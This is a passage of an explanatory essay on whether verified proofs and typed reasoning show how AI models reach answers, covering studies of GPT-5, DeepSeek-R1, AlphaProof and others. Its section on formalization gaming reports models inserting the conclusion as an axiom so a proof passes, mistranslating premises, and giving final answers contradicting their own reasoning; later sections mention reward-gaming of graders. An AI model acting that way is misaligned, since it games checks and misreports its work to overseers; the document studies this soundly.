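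The claim draws on the Curry–Howard correspondence, a precise match between proofs and programs. Many programming languages give every value a type, such as a whole number or a piece of text, and reject a program that uses a value of the wrong type. Under the correspondence, a statement is a type, and a proof of it is a program that produces a value of that type. A proof of "if P then Q" is a program that takes a proof of P and returns a proof of Q, and a proof of "P and Q" is a pair containing a proof of each. Lean works this way, so its kernel checks a proof by checking the types in a program.

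Perrier applies the idea to GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems, with a much smaller type system. Its main types are numbers, which may carry a unit such as dollars or a count of objects. Every step has to use one of a few rules, including these:

- Extract-Number takes a piece of text and returns a number.
- Compute-Add takes two numbers with the same unit and returns a number with that unit.
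- Compute-Mul takes two numbers and returns a number, which is in dollars if one of the inputs was.
- Therefore takes a number and returns it as the answer.

One problem describes a raspberry bush with 6 clusters of 20 fruit each and 67 single fruit, and asks for the total. GPT-5 wrote a short program for it, which Perrier's software displays as a derivation from the three given numbers:

6 × 20 = 120 [count]

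120 + 67 = 187 [count]

Therefore: 187 [count]

The software links each number to the steps that use it and then applies an acceptance test. In the relaxed version, at least 30% of the steps must have the inputs their rules require, and an unbroken path must lead from the given numbers to the answer. The strict version raises the 30% threshold to 80% and also requires consistent numbers, as well as consistent units in at least 80% of the calculations. The raspberry program passes both versions.

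GPT-5 wrote three programs for each problem. The system returned the most common answer among the programs it accepted, or no answer if it accepted none. In the baseline, GPT-5 gave only an answer.

| Method | Problems solved, out of 199 | Problems with an accepted program | Accuracy of accepted programs | Accuracy of rejected programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 19.6% | – | – | – |
| Relaxed test | 69.8% | 140 | 87.2% | 40.9% |
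| Strict test | 54.3% | 112 | 91.6% | 42.4% |

Accepted programs were right about twice as often as rejected ones, so acceptance is useful evidence that an answer is correct. The system solved fewer problems under the strict test because it gave no answer to 87 of them. But the test can't explain the whole gain over the baseline, since even the rejected programs were right twice as often as the bare answers. This comparison is rough because the accuracy figures cover 1,200 programs, while three for each of 199 problems would make only 597.

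### What the type check establishes

A solution can pass Perrier's test and still be invalid. If a model adds the three numbers in the raspberry problem, it gets 6 + 20 = 26 and then 26 + 67 = 93. The units agree, the sums are correct and the path reaches the answer, so this program would pass too. In Perrier's system the type of the answer is a count, so a well-typed program establishes only that its steps produce a count. In Lean, the statement 36 + 59 = 95 is itself the type, and a program with that type proves the statement.

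The strict test can also reject sound reasoning. In another of Perrier's examples, Joseph spends $500 in May and $60 less in June. The program correctly calculates 500 − 60 = 440 and 500 + 440 = 940, but labels the 60 as a count of objects instead of dollars. One of the two calculations fails the check on units, so the strict test rejects the program.

A richer type system could fix both problems and still not show how GPT-5 reached its answer. Perrier used GPT-5 through an API, which returns the model's text but not its activations. As evidence of faithfulness, Perrier compares the typed programs with the model's ordinary chains of thought. In 43% of cases, every operation in the program matched a line of the chain. At least half did in another 38%, and fewer than half did in the remaining 19%. These figures describe programs that the test had already accepted, so the 19% count against Perrier's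 suggestion that it filters out weakly matched reasoning.

Agreement between two texts from the same model doesn't show that either describes the computation behind them. Perrier concedes that the reasoning in the experiments may not be "necessarily causally driving the underlying model", and argues that the same method could later be applied to activations. A more direct test would be to change 120 to 130 in the raspberry program and check whether the model's answer changes to 197.

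Perrier calls the method proof-carrying chain of thought, after Necula and Lee's proof-carrying code. Necula and Lee's kernel ran the code that the proof was about, but GPT-5 wrote its answer as part of the program. If a calculator had run the accepted steps and returned the result instead, the program would accurately describe how the system as a whole produced 187, though it still would not explain how GPT-5 chose the steps.

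### Training explanations to match a verifier

Perrier checked text that a model had already learned to write. Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026), in *Decodable but Not Faithful*, instead used a checker's verdicts in training, to make a model's activations during an explanation contain the verdict. Each training example has a problem, an explanation and a short claim, such as "Lean accepts this proof". They minimise a sum of three losses:

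L = L(language) + λ₁ L(claim) + λ₂ L(consistency)

The first part of the loss trains the model to predict the next token, and the second trains it to make the right claim. The third averages the activations over the explanation, feeds the average to a simple classifier, and penalises both the classifier and the model if the classifier gets the checker's verdict wrong. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each part counts.

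They tested this on 1,000 examples of Lean theorems with correct or broken proofs. With the consistency loss, the classifier predicted Lean's verdict on new examples with 100% accuracy, compared with 49% to 51% without it. But as they describe the method, the classifier learns only through this loss, so without it we would expect the classifier to do no better than chance. In a more informative control, they trained the classifier on the wrong part of the text, and it reached 52%.

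A further test showed that the classifier had learned to follow the explanation rather than the proof. Ananthula and Kumarappan paired proofs with mismatched explanations, and in all 200 cases the classifier's prediction matched the explanation. For example, one theorem takes a proof of p and a proof of q and asks for a proof of "p and q". When the correct Lean proof, which pairs the two, came with an explanation saying that a proof of p alone is not enough, the classifier predicted that Lean would reject the proof. When a broken proof came with an approving explanation, it predicted that Lean would accept the proof. The explanations came from fixed sets of phrases, with separate sets for correct proofs and for each kind of error, so the classifier could predict a verdict from the wording alone. The model had also written neither the proofs nor the explanations, so the perfect score isn't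 evidence about how a model finds a proof.

The causal evidence that the explanation affects the claim comes from a simpler, artificial task. Patching the activations over the explanation in the network's first layer changed the claim to match in 73% to 89% of cases, against 31% for a network trained without the consistency loss. The comparable Lean experiment mainly measured the effect on the added classifier, and the effect on the model's own output was noisier.

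The last step tested what a trained model would write. In a set of examples about computer code, the classifier could recover an average of 98.6% of facts such as a program's running time from the activations, compared with 28.6% without the consistency loss, but the model's explanations were still wrong. Given selection sort, a method of sorting a list, the model produced correct tags, including a running time that grows with the square of the list's length, but wrote that the program "computes the sum of a list with a single pass". The running time given in the prose was right in about 18% of the cases reviewed, compared with the 33% expected from guessing among the three options.

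Ananthula and Kumarappan partly caused this failure by training the model on explanations that didn't match the code. They show that the consistency loss could not correct this, even when they increased its weight from 1 to 10,000. They say they use "unfaithful" only to mean that the prose and the tags describe different algorithms. Such prose describes the code incorrectly, which is different from misreporting how the model chose its tags.

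The models in these three experiments were small. The largest was GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, and others had only two to four layers. DeepSeek-R1 has more than 5,000 times as many parameters as GPT-2 and is unlikely to confuse sorting with adding. But the warning about evidence applies to models of any size, because a probe can find correct information in the activations while the model writes an explanation that contradicts it.

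### Valid proofs from inaccurate formalizations

A proof can also mislead because it proves the wrong statement. In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) looked for what they call formalization gaming, where a model mistranslates a problem in a way that lets its proof succeed. They gave 303 logic problems in English to GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. For each problem, the model had to decide whether a conclusion was true, false or uncertain given some premises. It translated the premises into Lean as axioms, which Lean accepts without proof, and then tried to prove the conclusion or its negation.

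Kim and colleagues found little gaming when the models did everything in one pass. When the models could choose any answer, they labeled 27% to 43% of conclusions uncertain, and they were right 94% to 98% of the time when they chose true or false. The researchers then told the models to prove that the conclusion was true and, in a separate run, that it was false, sometimes adding a hint that a literal translation might not be enough. If both proofs pass, the two translations must differ, unless the premises contradict each other. On the larger set of 203 problems, both proofs passed for only 7 to 11 problems per model, and most of those problems had contradictory premises. The researchers also classified 124 wrong answers with accepted proofs from the one-pass runs. According to another model used as a judge, 95 of them rested on an accurate formalization.

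The result changed when they split the work in two. In the first stage, a model wrote the axioms and the theorem. In the second, it had to supply the proof, with instructions not to change anything else. Over three runs on all the problems, GPT-5 added new axioms in 107 cases. Kim and colleagues excluded two of these because the problems themselves were faulty, and had the judge classify the rest:

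| What GPT-5 added | Cases |
|---|---|
| The conclusion itself | 59 |
| Common knowledge missing from the premises | 17 |
| An invented fact | 13 |
| An axiom that made the premises contradictory | 12 |
| Something else | 2 |
| An addition the judge considered accurate | 2 |

If the conclusion is an axiom, the proof only has to cite it. On problems where GPT-5 added such an axiom in only some runs, those runs took more attempts on average (2.06, against 1.31 for the others), so the model probably added the axiom after failing to prove the conclusion without it. DeepSeek-R1 added an axiom only once. Its errors came in the first stage, and the later proof does not reveal them.

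One problem shows both patterns. A premise is that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion is that it won the most in the last summer Olympics. A proof needs a further rule that connects winning in a place with winning at an event held there. GPT-5 translated the premise accurately, could not finish the proof and added the conclusion as an axiom, but then gave its answer as uncertain. DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as if it already stated the conclusion. Its reasoning included the remark that this reading "would make the theorem trivial", but the model used it anyway and answered that the conclusion was true, and the judge missed the mistranslation.

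These are failures of formalization, which a reader can detect by comparing the texts. A proof that assumes its conclusion may even be a fairly faithful record, since it shows what the model relied on.

In Case 41, the transcript shows that the reasoning was also a poor account of the answer. The problem concerned "a design by Max", which DeepSeek-R1 translated as a design that Max adores. In its reasoning, the model acknowledged this interpretation and concluded that the answer was "uncertain", but it then answered "true". The correct answer was "false". The judge missed the change of meaning here as well, so Kim and colleagues warn that there may be more gaming than they found.

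### Right answers with invalid steps

Some researchers train models on the steps of a known algorithm so that they can check whether the model's steps are valid. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) does this with A*, a standard algorithm for finding a route through a maze. A* keeps one list of places still to explore and another of places it has finished with. The model writes out a series of changes to these lists and then gives a route. A checker carries out the same changes, rejects the series if any is impossible, and compares the resulting route with the model's.

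*Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) reports that valid steps and correct routes are only loosely correlated in experiments like these, especially on mazes unlike those in training. A model that writes impossible steps and then a correct route can't have found the route by following those steps as written.

Invalid steps may still be useful. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), researchers trained small models on school-style arithmetic problems with damaged solutions. For one model, they shuffled the words in the first 30% of each solution's sentences. It still solved 75% of problems with 15 operations and 44% of problems with 20 operations, which was more operations than any training problem had. A model trained to give only the answer solved 25% and 18%. When each problem was paired with another problem's solution, the scores were 20%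 and 17%, so the text had to relate to the question. The partly shuffled solutions would fail any check of validity, but writing them seems to have helped the model reach its answers.

### An audit of reasoning learned from rewards for answers

In *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found much more orderly reasoning in a model rewarded only for its final answers. Each problem lists facts and rules about people, such as "If Alice is abcde, Alice is bcdef", followed by four possible conclusions, only one of which can be derived. The attributes are random strings of letters, so the model can't use knowledge about the world. They trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. An answer earned a reward of 1 if it was correct and in the required format,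 and 0 otherwise.

They then sampled 2,000 solutions to new problems and audited the 1,768 that ended in the right answer. A program extracted every plain assertion about a person, leaving out suppositions, and a theorem prover tested whether each one followed from the facts given in the problem. For comparison, they audited a second model that had learned by imitating correct proofs.

| | Rewarded for answers | Trained on correct proofs |
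|---|---|---|
| Solutions with the right answer | 1,768 of 2,000 | 1,941 of 2,000 |
| Assertions per solution | 50.5 | 6.6 |
| Assertions that follow from the facts | 94.6% | 98.2% |
| Solutions that state the chosen conclusion as derived | 96.5% | 97.7% |
| Solutions whose earlier assertions support the answer | 89.4% | 97.7% |

Wang and colleagues call this a proof-faithfulness audit, but it measures validity. The prover checked the assertions against the facts, without any information about how the model used them. Even the successful solutions contained an average of nearly three assertions that did not follow, which the model may have ignored or corrected later. In about one solution in ten, the earlier assertions did not establish the answer. The researchers point out that some of these solutions contain sound reasoning, such as ruling out the other three options.

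The training results are better evidence that the model needed its reasoning. Before training, Qwen3-4B chose the right conclusion about 34% of the time, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. As its accuracy rose to 90%, its average response grew from about 1,700 tokens to 5,600. When the researchers rewarded only the format, or gave rewards at random, the responses became shorter and accuracy barely changed. This suggests the model was working the answers out in writing. To test this directly, the researchers would have had to cut or alter the reasoning, as Lanham and colleagues did.

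The model trained on correct proofs wrote cleaner proofs, but this mainly shows that it copied its examples well. Its average score on eight other benchmarks fell from 49.4% to 24.1%, while the average for the model rewarded for answers rose to 55.7%. The cleaner proofs therefore did not indicate a better general ability to reason.

### When a network skips its own steps

A valid chain can come from a network that uses its written step or from one that ignores it. Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, produced both kinds by training small networks on short chains of arithmetic. One chain is

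2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96.

The arithmetic is modulo 97, so numbers wrap around after 96 and −1 becomes 96. The network receives the first expression and has to write the rest.

They define faithfulness in two ways. Under the weaker definition, the middle step and the answer both have to be correct. Under the stronger one, the answer has to follow from the middle step even when someone changes that step. If we replace 18 with 50, a network that reasons stepwise should answer 31, because 50 − 19 = 31. A network that skips the step will still answer 96, which it computes directly from the first expression. Without the change, both networks can write the same correct chain, and a checker would accept it from either.

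To see which method networks learn, the researchers introduced errors into the training data. They replaced a number in some of the first expressions and some of the middle steps with a random one, but left the final answers as they were. With errors in 1% of the first expressions and 10% of the middle steps, a network went through three stages:

1. Stepwise reasoning: it calculated the answer from the middle step. This is easier to learn because it takes one operation instead of two.
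2. Mixed reasoning: it compared the two expressions. If they disagreed, it gave nearly equal probability to every number, as if it didn't know which to believe.
3. Skip-step reasoning: it calculated the answer from the first expression, which was the more reliable guide in this data.

With the error rates reversed, the network kept to stepwise reasoning. With 10% errors in both places, it stayed in the mixed stage. With no errors, the networks learned to use the middle step, although skipping it would have fitted the training data just as well. When the first expression took three operations instead of two, the error rate in the middle step had to be higher before networks began to skip it.

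A checker would detect part of the change. As errors in the middle steps became more common, networks more often wrote a wrong step followed by the right answer, and a checker would reject those chains. It would accept the others, even though the network had not used the middle step in those either.

These networks had three layers and wrote a single intermediate step, so their error rates don't carry over to large models. The effect of difficulty may well carry over, since it agrees with the finding from METR and others that models rely more on their reasoning when the answer is hard to reach without it. Wang, Alazali and Zhong also suggest that long training on written examples could make a model less faithful, though they did not test this on a language model or study reinforcement learning.

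### What rewards from a proof checker select for

Developers often train provers by reinforcement learning, with Lean's verdict as the reward. Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, describe a common version. The model writes a group of proofs for the same theorem, and each one receives a reward r of 1 if Lean accepts it and 0 if not. Training then makes each proof more or less likely according to its advantage:

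advantage = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose a model makes eight attempts and two pass. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each successful proof has an advantage of about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Both successful proofs get the same advantage even if the model recalled one from its training data and worked out the other.

Kim and Yun make the reward more detailed. Lean proofs often consist of tactics, which are commands that each transform what remains to be proved. If the whole proof passes, every tactic scores 1. If it fails, the tactics before the first error get one score and the rest get another. Kim and Yun treat everything after an error as wrong because the model wrote it as the continuation of an invalid proof.

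With 64 attempts per theorem, the method raised the success rate of STP-Lean, a prover with 7 billion parameters, from 56.7% to 59.2% on MiniF2F, a set of competition problems. On ProofNet, a set of university-level theorems, the rate stayed about the same, at 19.1% before and 19.0% after. A second prover improved slightly on both sets. The method gives the model better information about where a proof went wrong, but the scores still depend only on the theorem and the text of the proof. The scores also follow the order of the steps on the page, but a model may settle on a late step first, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did with its rhymes.

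Rewarding a model for proofs that pass a checker influences its computation indirectly. Training strengthens whatever process tends to produce accepted proofs, and on a stream of new theorems, a general method will earn more reward than recalling old proofs. But the reward doesn't depend on whether the proof reflects the process that produced it.

Rewards for correct answers don't require valid steps either. In the maze experiments, reinforcement learning improved the routes without necessarily making the steps more valid. The steps of models that had learned from unrelated mazes' steps remained almost entirely invalid even as the models found more correct routes. Qwen3-4B, by contrast, wrote mostly valid assertions after training with a similar reward. A likely reason is that it could already reason in English, and the reward strengthened an approach that worked. The maze models had started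 by writing steps unrelated to the maze they were solving, and the reward didn't penalize this.

*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes two properties that reasoning may lack even when training rewards correct answers. The first is that the reasoning affects the model's answer. The second is that the reasoning is complete enough for another model, given nothing else, to work out which answer it supports. A proof can fully meet the second condition without affecting the answer. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes evidence that rewarding correct answers makes reasoning more faithful at first, but that the improvement then levels off. Rewarding the reasoning itself can be worse if another model grades it, because the trained model may learn to write fluent, confident justifications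 that the grader scores highly.

Ananthula and Kumarappan propose rewarding a model when a verifier confirms the claims in its explanation. That should reduce errors like the confusion between sorting and summing. But it would also reward a model that did a sum another way and then correctly explained carrying.

A reward can favour faithful accounts only if it uses information that isn't in the finished text, such as how the answer changes when someone alters a step. *CRoS* (2026) takes this approach with scrambled chains of thought, and reports better accuracy and more faithful reasoning. Such a reward favours reasoning that affects the answer, but text can affect an answer without describing how the model used it, as the models that learned from partly scrambled arithmetic appear to show.

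## How AI systems that publish checked proofs find their answers

A Lean file doesn't record how its proof was produced, but developers of proving systems often publish descriptions of how their systems work, and sometimes logs. From these, readers can learn system-level facts, such as which program found the answer and whether it did so before the proof existed.

### One model for the answer, another for the proof

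Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Discover and Prove*, built a system that completely separates the two jobs. It works on competition problems that ask for an answer, such as "determine all real numbers x". Most Lean collections of such problems already include the answer in the statement, which Liu and colleagues call Easy Mode. In Hard Mode, the Lean file has two gaps, one for the answer and one for the proof. Their system fills them in four steps:

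1. Solve: GPT-OSS-120B reads the problem in English and writes a solution.
2. Check: the same model looks for errors in its solution and corrects them, for up to 30 rounds.
3. Rewrite: it puts its answer into the first gap, which turns the problem into an Easy Mode one.
4. Prove: Goedel-Prover-V2, a different model trained to write Lean, makes up to 32 attempts to fill the second gap.

One of their examples adapts a problem from the 1962 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). It asks for all real numbers x such that

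√(√(3 − x) − √(x + 1)) > 1/2.

The answer is −1 ≤ x < 1 − √127/32. In Hard Mode, the system has to supply this set and prove that it contains exactly the numbers that satisfy the inequality. The Easy Mode version provides the interval and requires only a proof that every x satisfying the inequality lies in it, not that every number in the interval works. A prover could therefore succeed even if the interval were too wide. The Easy Mode version also drops the outer square root, so its upper endpoint is 1 − √31/8, which is correct for the simpler inequality √(3 − x) − √(x + 1) > 1/2.

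Someone who doesn't know the endpoint has to solve for it. The two sides of the original inequality are equal when √(3 − x) − √(x + 1) = 1/4. Writing u for 1 − x and squaring gives

4 − 2√(4 − u²) = 1/16,

and squaring again gives u² = 127/1024, so u = √127/32.

Someone who already has the endpoint can skip all this. At that point the inner roots are (√127 + 1)/8 and (√127 − 1)/8. They differ by 1/4, so the left side of the inequality equals 1/2. The left side exists only for x between −1 and 1, and it falls as x rises, so the solutions run from −1 up to but not including the endpoint. This proof is complete, but it doesn't show where 127 came from.

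Goedel-Prover-V2 is the second model, and Liu and colleagues explain that the only part of the first model's reasoning it receives is the proposed answer. It would receive the same Lean statement whether GPT-OSS-120B squared twice, tried numbers until it found a pattern, or recalled the answer from a book. The two models may still use similar arguments because they have learned much of the same mathematics, but the Lean proof can't be a report of how the first model found the answer.

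The results also show that the answers didn't depend on the proofs:

| Problem set | Problems that ask for an answer | Right answers | Proved in Hard Mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| PutnamBench | 340 | 293 | 19 |
| CombiBench | 45 | 32 | 1 |
| MiniF2F-Hard | 197 | 197 | 168 |
| FIMO-Hard | 70 | 43 | 0 |

On PutnamBench, which contains problems from the Putnam competition, the system found 86% of the answers but proved fewer than 6%. The other right answers had no Lean proof, so they could not have come from one. The gap is much smaller on the easier problems in MiniF2F-Hard. The gap exists partly because Lean is hard to write, but also because a model can reach a right answer by a guess or an incomplete argument.

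### Answers that nobody derived

When Liu and colleagues also gave the prover both gaps at once, it proved 23 of the 660 PutnamBench problems, compared with 36 for the full system. It sometimes cheated by copying the problem's conditions into the answer.

Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers*, give the example of a prover that is asked to find all real x with x² = 4 and answers "the set of all x with x² = 4". Lean accepts this because the set is equal to itself. They write that Lean checks "only the proof, not whether the answer was derived".

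Lin and colleagues' system gives the prover several candidate answers together and trains it to write one proof that works for as many of them as possible. This can expose an inaccurate formalization. One problem asks how many children can share 12 candies if each child gets 4. The Lean version left out the 4 and asked only for a number that divides 12, so the same proof passed with 3 as the answer and again with 6. Since the problem has only one answer, the Lean statement had to be wrong. The system flagged at least 6.1% of the statements from three translation models this way. The example also shows that a proof may reveal little about why a model chose its answer, since a proof that works for both 3 and 6 can't explain why the model preferred 3.

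### Five hundred guesses at the 2024 olympiad

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof proved three of the six problems, and a separate geometry program proved a fourth. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) describe how AlphaProof works in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*. Experts translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand. Four of these asked for an answer, which the experts left blank in the Lean version.

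Hubert and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro, a general language model with access to Python, rather than AlphaProof to generate 500 candidate answers. They set Gemini up to include the right answer on the list, even if most of the others were wrong. AlphaProof then spent up to ten minutes trying to refute each candidate.

Problem 1 shows what a refutation can look like. It asks for all real numbers α such that

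⌊α⌋ + ⌊2α⌋ + … + ⌊nα⌋

is a multiple of n for every positive whole number n, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. Someone might guess that every whole number works. But if α = 1 and n = 2, the sum is 1 + 2 = 3, which isn't a multiple of 2. The correct answer is the even whole numbers, including zero and the negative ones.

| Problem | Right answer among the candidates | Wrong candidates refuted | Outcome |
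|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | Yes | 99% | Proved |
| P2 | Yes | 98% | Proved |
| P5 | Yes | Not reported | Not proved |
| P6 | Yes | 7% | Proved |

For the first two problems, the system found the answer largely by guessing and eliminating candidates. Hubert and colleagues write that AlphaProof rapidly refuted "the vast majority" of the wrong candidates, but on P6, the hardest problem of the competition, 93% of the wrong candidates survived the quick test, so refutation did little to identify the answer. P5 shows again that having the right answer may not be enough to find a proof.

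Each of the three proofs took a further two to three days of computing. Two mathematicians, Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers, gave all three full marks.

The paper published in 2025 makes clear that the answers came from Gemini, but the first public description was less precise. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) stated that AlphaProof "generates solution candidates and then proves or disproves them". A reader would naturally conclude that AlphaProof had produced the answers, although the acknowledgements mention separate leads for "final answer determination".

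### What a finished proof keeps of the search

Once AlphaProof has a complete statement, it searches for a proof one tactic at a time. Its network, which has 3 billion parameters, reads the current state of the proof, meaning the known facts and the goals that remain. It suggests tactics and estimates how many more steps the proof needs. The search builds a tree in which each branch is a sequence of tactics, and repeats three operations:

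- Selection: follow the most promising branch to a state that the search hasn't yet explored.
- Expansion: have the network suggest several tactics there, run them in Lean, and discard those that fail.
- Backpropagation: use the network's estimate for the new state to update the estimates along the branch.

To select a branch, AlphaProof gives each tactic a priority that works roughly like this:

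priority = estimated value + weight × network's preference × √(visits to the state) / (visits to the tactic + 1)

The search lowers the priority of a tactic it has tried often without success and tries others instead. Failed branches therefore help determine which branch eventually succeeds.

The finished proof contains only the successful branch, without the failed tactics, the estimates or the refuted answers. It may also misrepresent the order of the work. When a tactic splits a goal into several parts, the search prioritizes the part that looks hardest, which may not come first in the proof. If two tactics lead to the same state, AlphaProof chooses which to keep by favoring shorter length and running time, so the tactic in the file may not be the one that first reached that state.

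For hard problems, the file also leaves out a period of training. Gemini generated hundreds of thousands of variants of each problem, such as simpler or more general versions. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove them and retrained its network on the successes before returning to the original problem. All three olympiad proofs relied on this process. The network could have learned the decisive step from a variant that doesn't appear in the proof.

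Even a single tactic can conceal a search. In the supplement to their paper, Hubert and colleagues print AlphaProof's proof of a problem from the 2020 IMO. Given a ≥ b ≥ c ≥ d > 0 and a + b + c + d = 1, the task is to show that

(a + 2b + 3c + 4d) aᵃ bᵇ cᶜ dᵈ < 1.

The proof has two tactics. The first brings in a standard inequality between averages, which implies that aᵃ bᵇ cᶜ dᵈ is at most a² + b² + c² + d². This leaves the task of showing that

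(a + 2b + 3c + 4d)(a² + b² + c² + d²) < 1.

The second tactic, "nlinarith", is a program that multiplies known facts and looks for a combination that gives the result. AlphaProof supplied it with hints, including facts about the cubes of a − b, b − c, c − d and 1 − a. The file shows these hints, but not which others AlphaProof tried. It also omits the products nlinarith needed. Lean works those out again when it runs the file.

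### When the steps do record the search

AlphaProof's files are still better records of how the proof was found than most proofs are. At each state on the successful branch, the network suggested a tactic, Lean ran it, and the resulting state became the input for the network's next suggestion. If Lean had returned a different state, the network might have suggested something else. A model that writes a whole proof in one pass gets no such response between steps.

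The accepted tactics meet Barez and colleagues' condition of causal relevance, because each one changed what the system did next. They don't meet the condition of completeness, because the failed branches also affected the search. The file is therefore a faithful account of the branch that led from the theorem to a proof, but not of the order in which the system worked or of everything that influenced the result.

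Some of these proofs contain unnecessary steps left over from the search. In its proof of a 2016 Putnam problem about an integral, AlphaProof considers separately the case where there are no real numbers and the case where there are some. The first case is impossible and is ruled out with one Lean tactic. The split seems to contribute nothing to the rest of the proof, and a mathematician would delete it. During training, AlphaProof loses a point for every tactic it uses, which encourages short proofs but evidently doesn't remove every unnecessary step.

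An odd step like this is some evidence that the text comes directly from a search, much as the unusual pair −7 and 9 was evidence about how someone found a greatest common divisor. Editing the proof for readability would remove that evidence.

### Open problems and AlphaProof Nexus

AlphaProof Nexus, the successor to AlphaProof, combines finding answers with proving them. Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) describe the system in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*. Gemini 3.1 Pro repeatedly edits a Lean file, using Lean's error messages to decide what to change. The full version can also send individual gaps in a proof to AlphaProof and draw on a shared collection of earlier attempts, which another model ranks. It solved 9 of 353 open problems from a list associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős and proved 44 of 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia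 of number sequences.

Tsoukalas and colleagues print part of a log for Erdős problem 125. Let A be the set of whole numbers whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1, and let B be the same for base 4. The problem is whether the sums of a member of A and a member of B have positive lower density, meaning that they make up at least some fixed positive share of the numbers up to N once N is large enough. The Lean statement has a slot for "True" or "False".

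After about five minutes of reasoning, the model wrote that the answer "should be False since the lower density is 0". It put False in the answer slot and drafted a proof with several unproved steps. AlphaProof proved three of them but not the main one, so the model split that one into smaller steps. The first was to find powers of 3 and 4 that lie close together, and the second was to show that the sums have gaps near such powers.

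A small case shows why this works. The numbers 3⁵ = 243 and 4⁴ = 256 are close together. The largest member of A below 243 is 121 and the largest member of B below 256 is 85, which add up to 206. Any sum that uses a larger member of A or B is at least 243, so no sum falls between 207 and 242. The full proof uses such near-matches repeatedly to thin out the sums until their lower density is zero. After four more rounds of edits, AlphaProof filled all the remaining gaps in the proof.

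In this log, the system had the answer before it had the proof. The reason it wrote down, that the lower density is 0, only restates the answer. The system can also change its answer when a proof attempt fails, which the prover in *Discover and Prove* can't do. An example prompt for the same problem includes an earlier attempt with the answer False and a current draft with the answer True.

In another case, the proof and the answer were more closely connected. Tsoukalas and colleagues wanted a better guarantee of how quickly a certain optimisation algorithm approaches its solution. The speed depends on the algorithm's schedule, which sets how far it moves at each step. They did not specify a schedule, so the system searched for a schedule and a proof at the same time, and it found a new schedule with a stronger guarantee. Searching for a proof probably helped to determine the answer, because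 a schedule was only useful if the proof worked.

In a third case, the answer came from ordinary numerical calculation. The system was working on a question from the mathematician Ben Green's list of open problems, about whether two families of functions are the same. It proved a version for real-valued functions, but Green explained that the question was about complex-valued ones. Approximate calculations then suggested a counterexample, which the researchers stated in Lean and the system proved correct. The proof doesn't rely on those calculations, just as Archimedes' proofs didn't rely on the lever arguments that had suggested his results.

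The researchers later ran simpler versions of the system on the nine Erdős problems. The most basic version, which used only Gemini and Lean, also solved all nine, although it cost more on the hardest. So systems that search in quite different ways can prove the same theorem.

Many readers will not see these Lean files. Members of the team wrote up selected proofs in ordinary language, with the help of drafts from the system. These texts explain proofs that already existed, and their order and emphasis come partly from the people who wrote them.

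### Theory first, Lean afterwards

Other projects use Lean only after the mathematics is finished. In *Formally Verified Autoresearch for Analyzing the Expressivity of Multi-Head Attention*, Viswanathan, Dimitrov and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol how many attention heads, which work in parallel, a single-layer network needs to compute a given yes-or-no function of a string of bits.

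One of the model's results gives the exact number of heads the network needs for any function that depends only on how many of the bits are 1. It equals the number of times the function's output changes as the number of 1s rises from none to all. For example, parity tests whether the number of 1s is odd. With three bits, its outputs for zero, one, two and three 1s are no, yes, no and yes. The output changes three times, so the network needs three heads.

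The model worked on the theory for about 9 hours and 38 minutes, using ordinary language and small Python calculations but not Lean. The researchers then asked it to formalize the main results, which took 22 minutes. The Lean proofs can't have been how the model found the results, since the theorems and their proofs already existed. But they may still follow the original arguments, because the same model wrote them and had access to those arguments. This makes them more informative about how the model reached its results than a proof from a separate model that receives only the answer.

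The researchers then chose which theorems to present and reorganised the Lean code to make it readable and reusable, so the layout of the final files is partly their work.

Viswanathan and colleagues also published the log, which includes much that the proofs leave out. The model explored thirteen families of approaches and abandoned some when calculations on small cases produced counterexamples. It repeated an incorrect explanation before correcting it, and proposed a new bound that it later removed because an existing one was stronger. According to a footnote, however, the model had already obtained the results in an earlier run, and the published log comes from a second run with no access to the first. Viswanathan and colleagues believe that their main observations apply to both runs, but because the log records a rediscovery, it may not show how the model first found the theorems, even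 if it is accurate in every detail.

The need for a formal proof shaped one of their results. They wanted a function that needs more heads than a general lower bound suggests. In a separate session, the model found one with 128 bits, and they asked it for smaller examples that would be easy to prove in Lean. The published example has ten bits. Someone who reads only the paper's theorem might not realize that this function was chosen partly because it suited the checker.

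### The Navier–Stokes proof and the question of origin

The history of a proof can also help decide who deserves credit. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had proved that the three-dimensional Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can develop a singularity in finite time. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that the company then released a written explanation, a paper and a Lean version.

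OpenAI also said that about 10,000 agents working at the same time reached the result in 88 hours, according to The Next Web. Formalizing it took another 17 hours, as noze's *Navier-Stokes and augmented intellectual work* reports from the company's figures, and the whole effort produced 130 billion tokens of output. As in the attention study, the formalization followed the solution. These figures describe the scale and order of the work, but not which agent had the decisive idea or where that idea came from.

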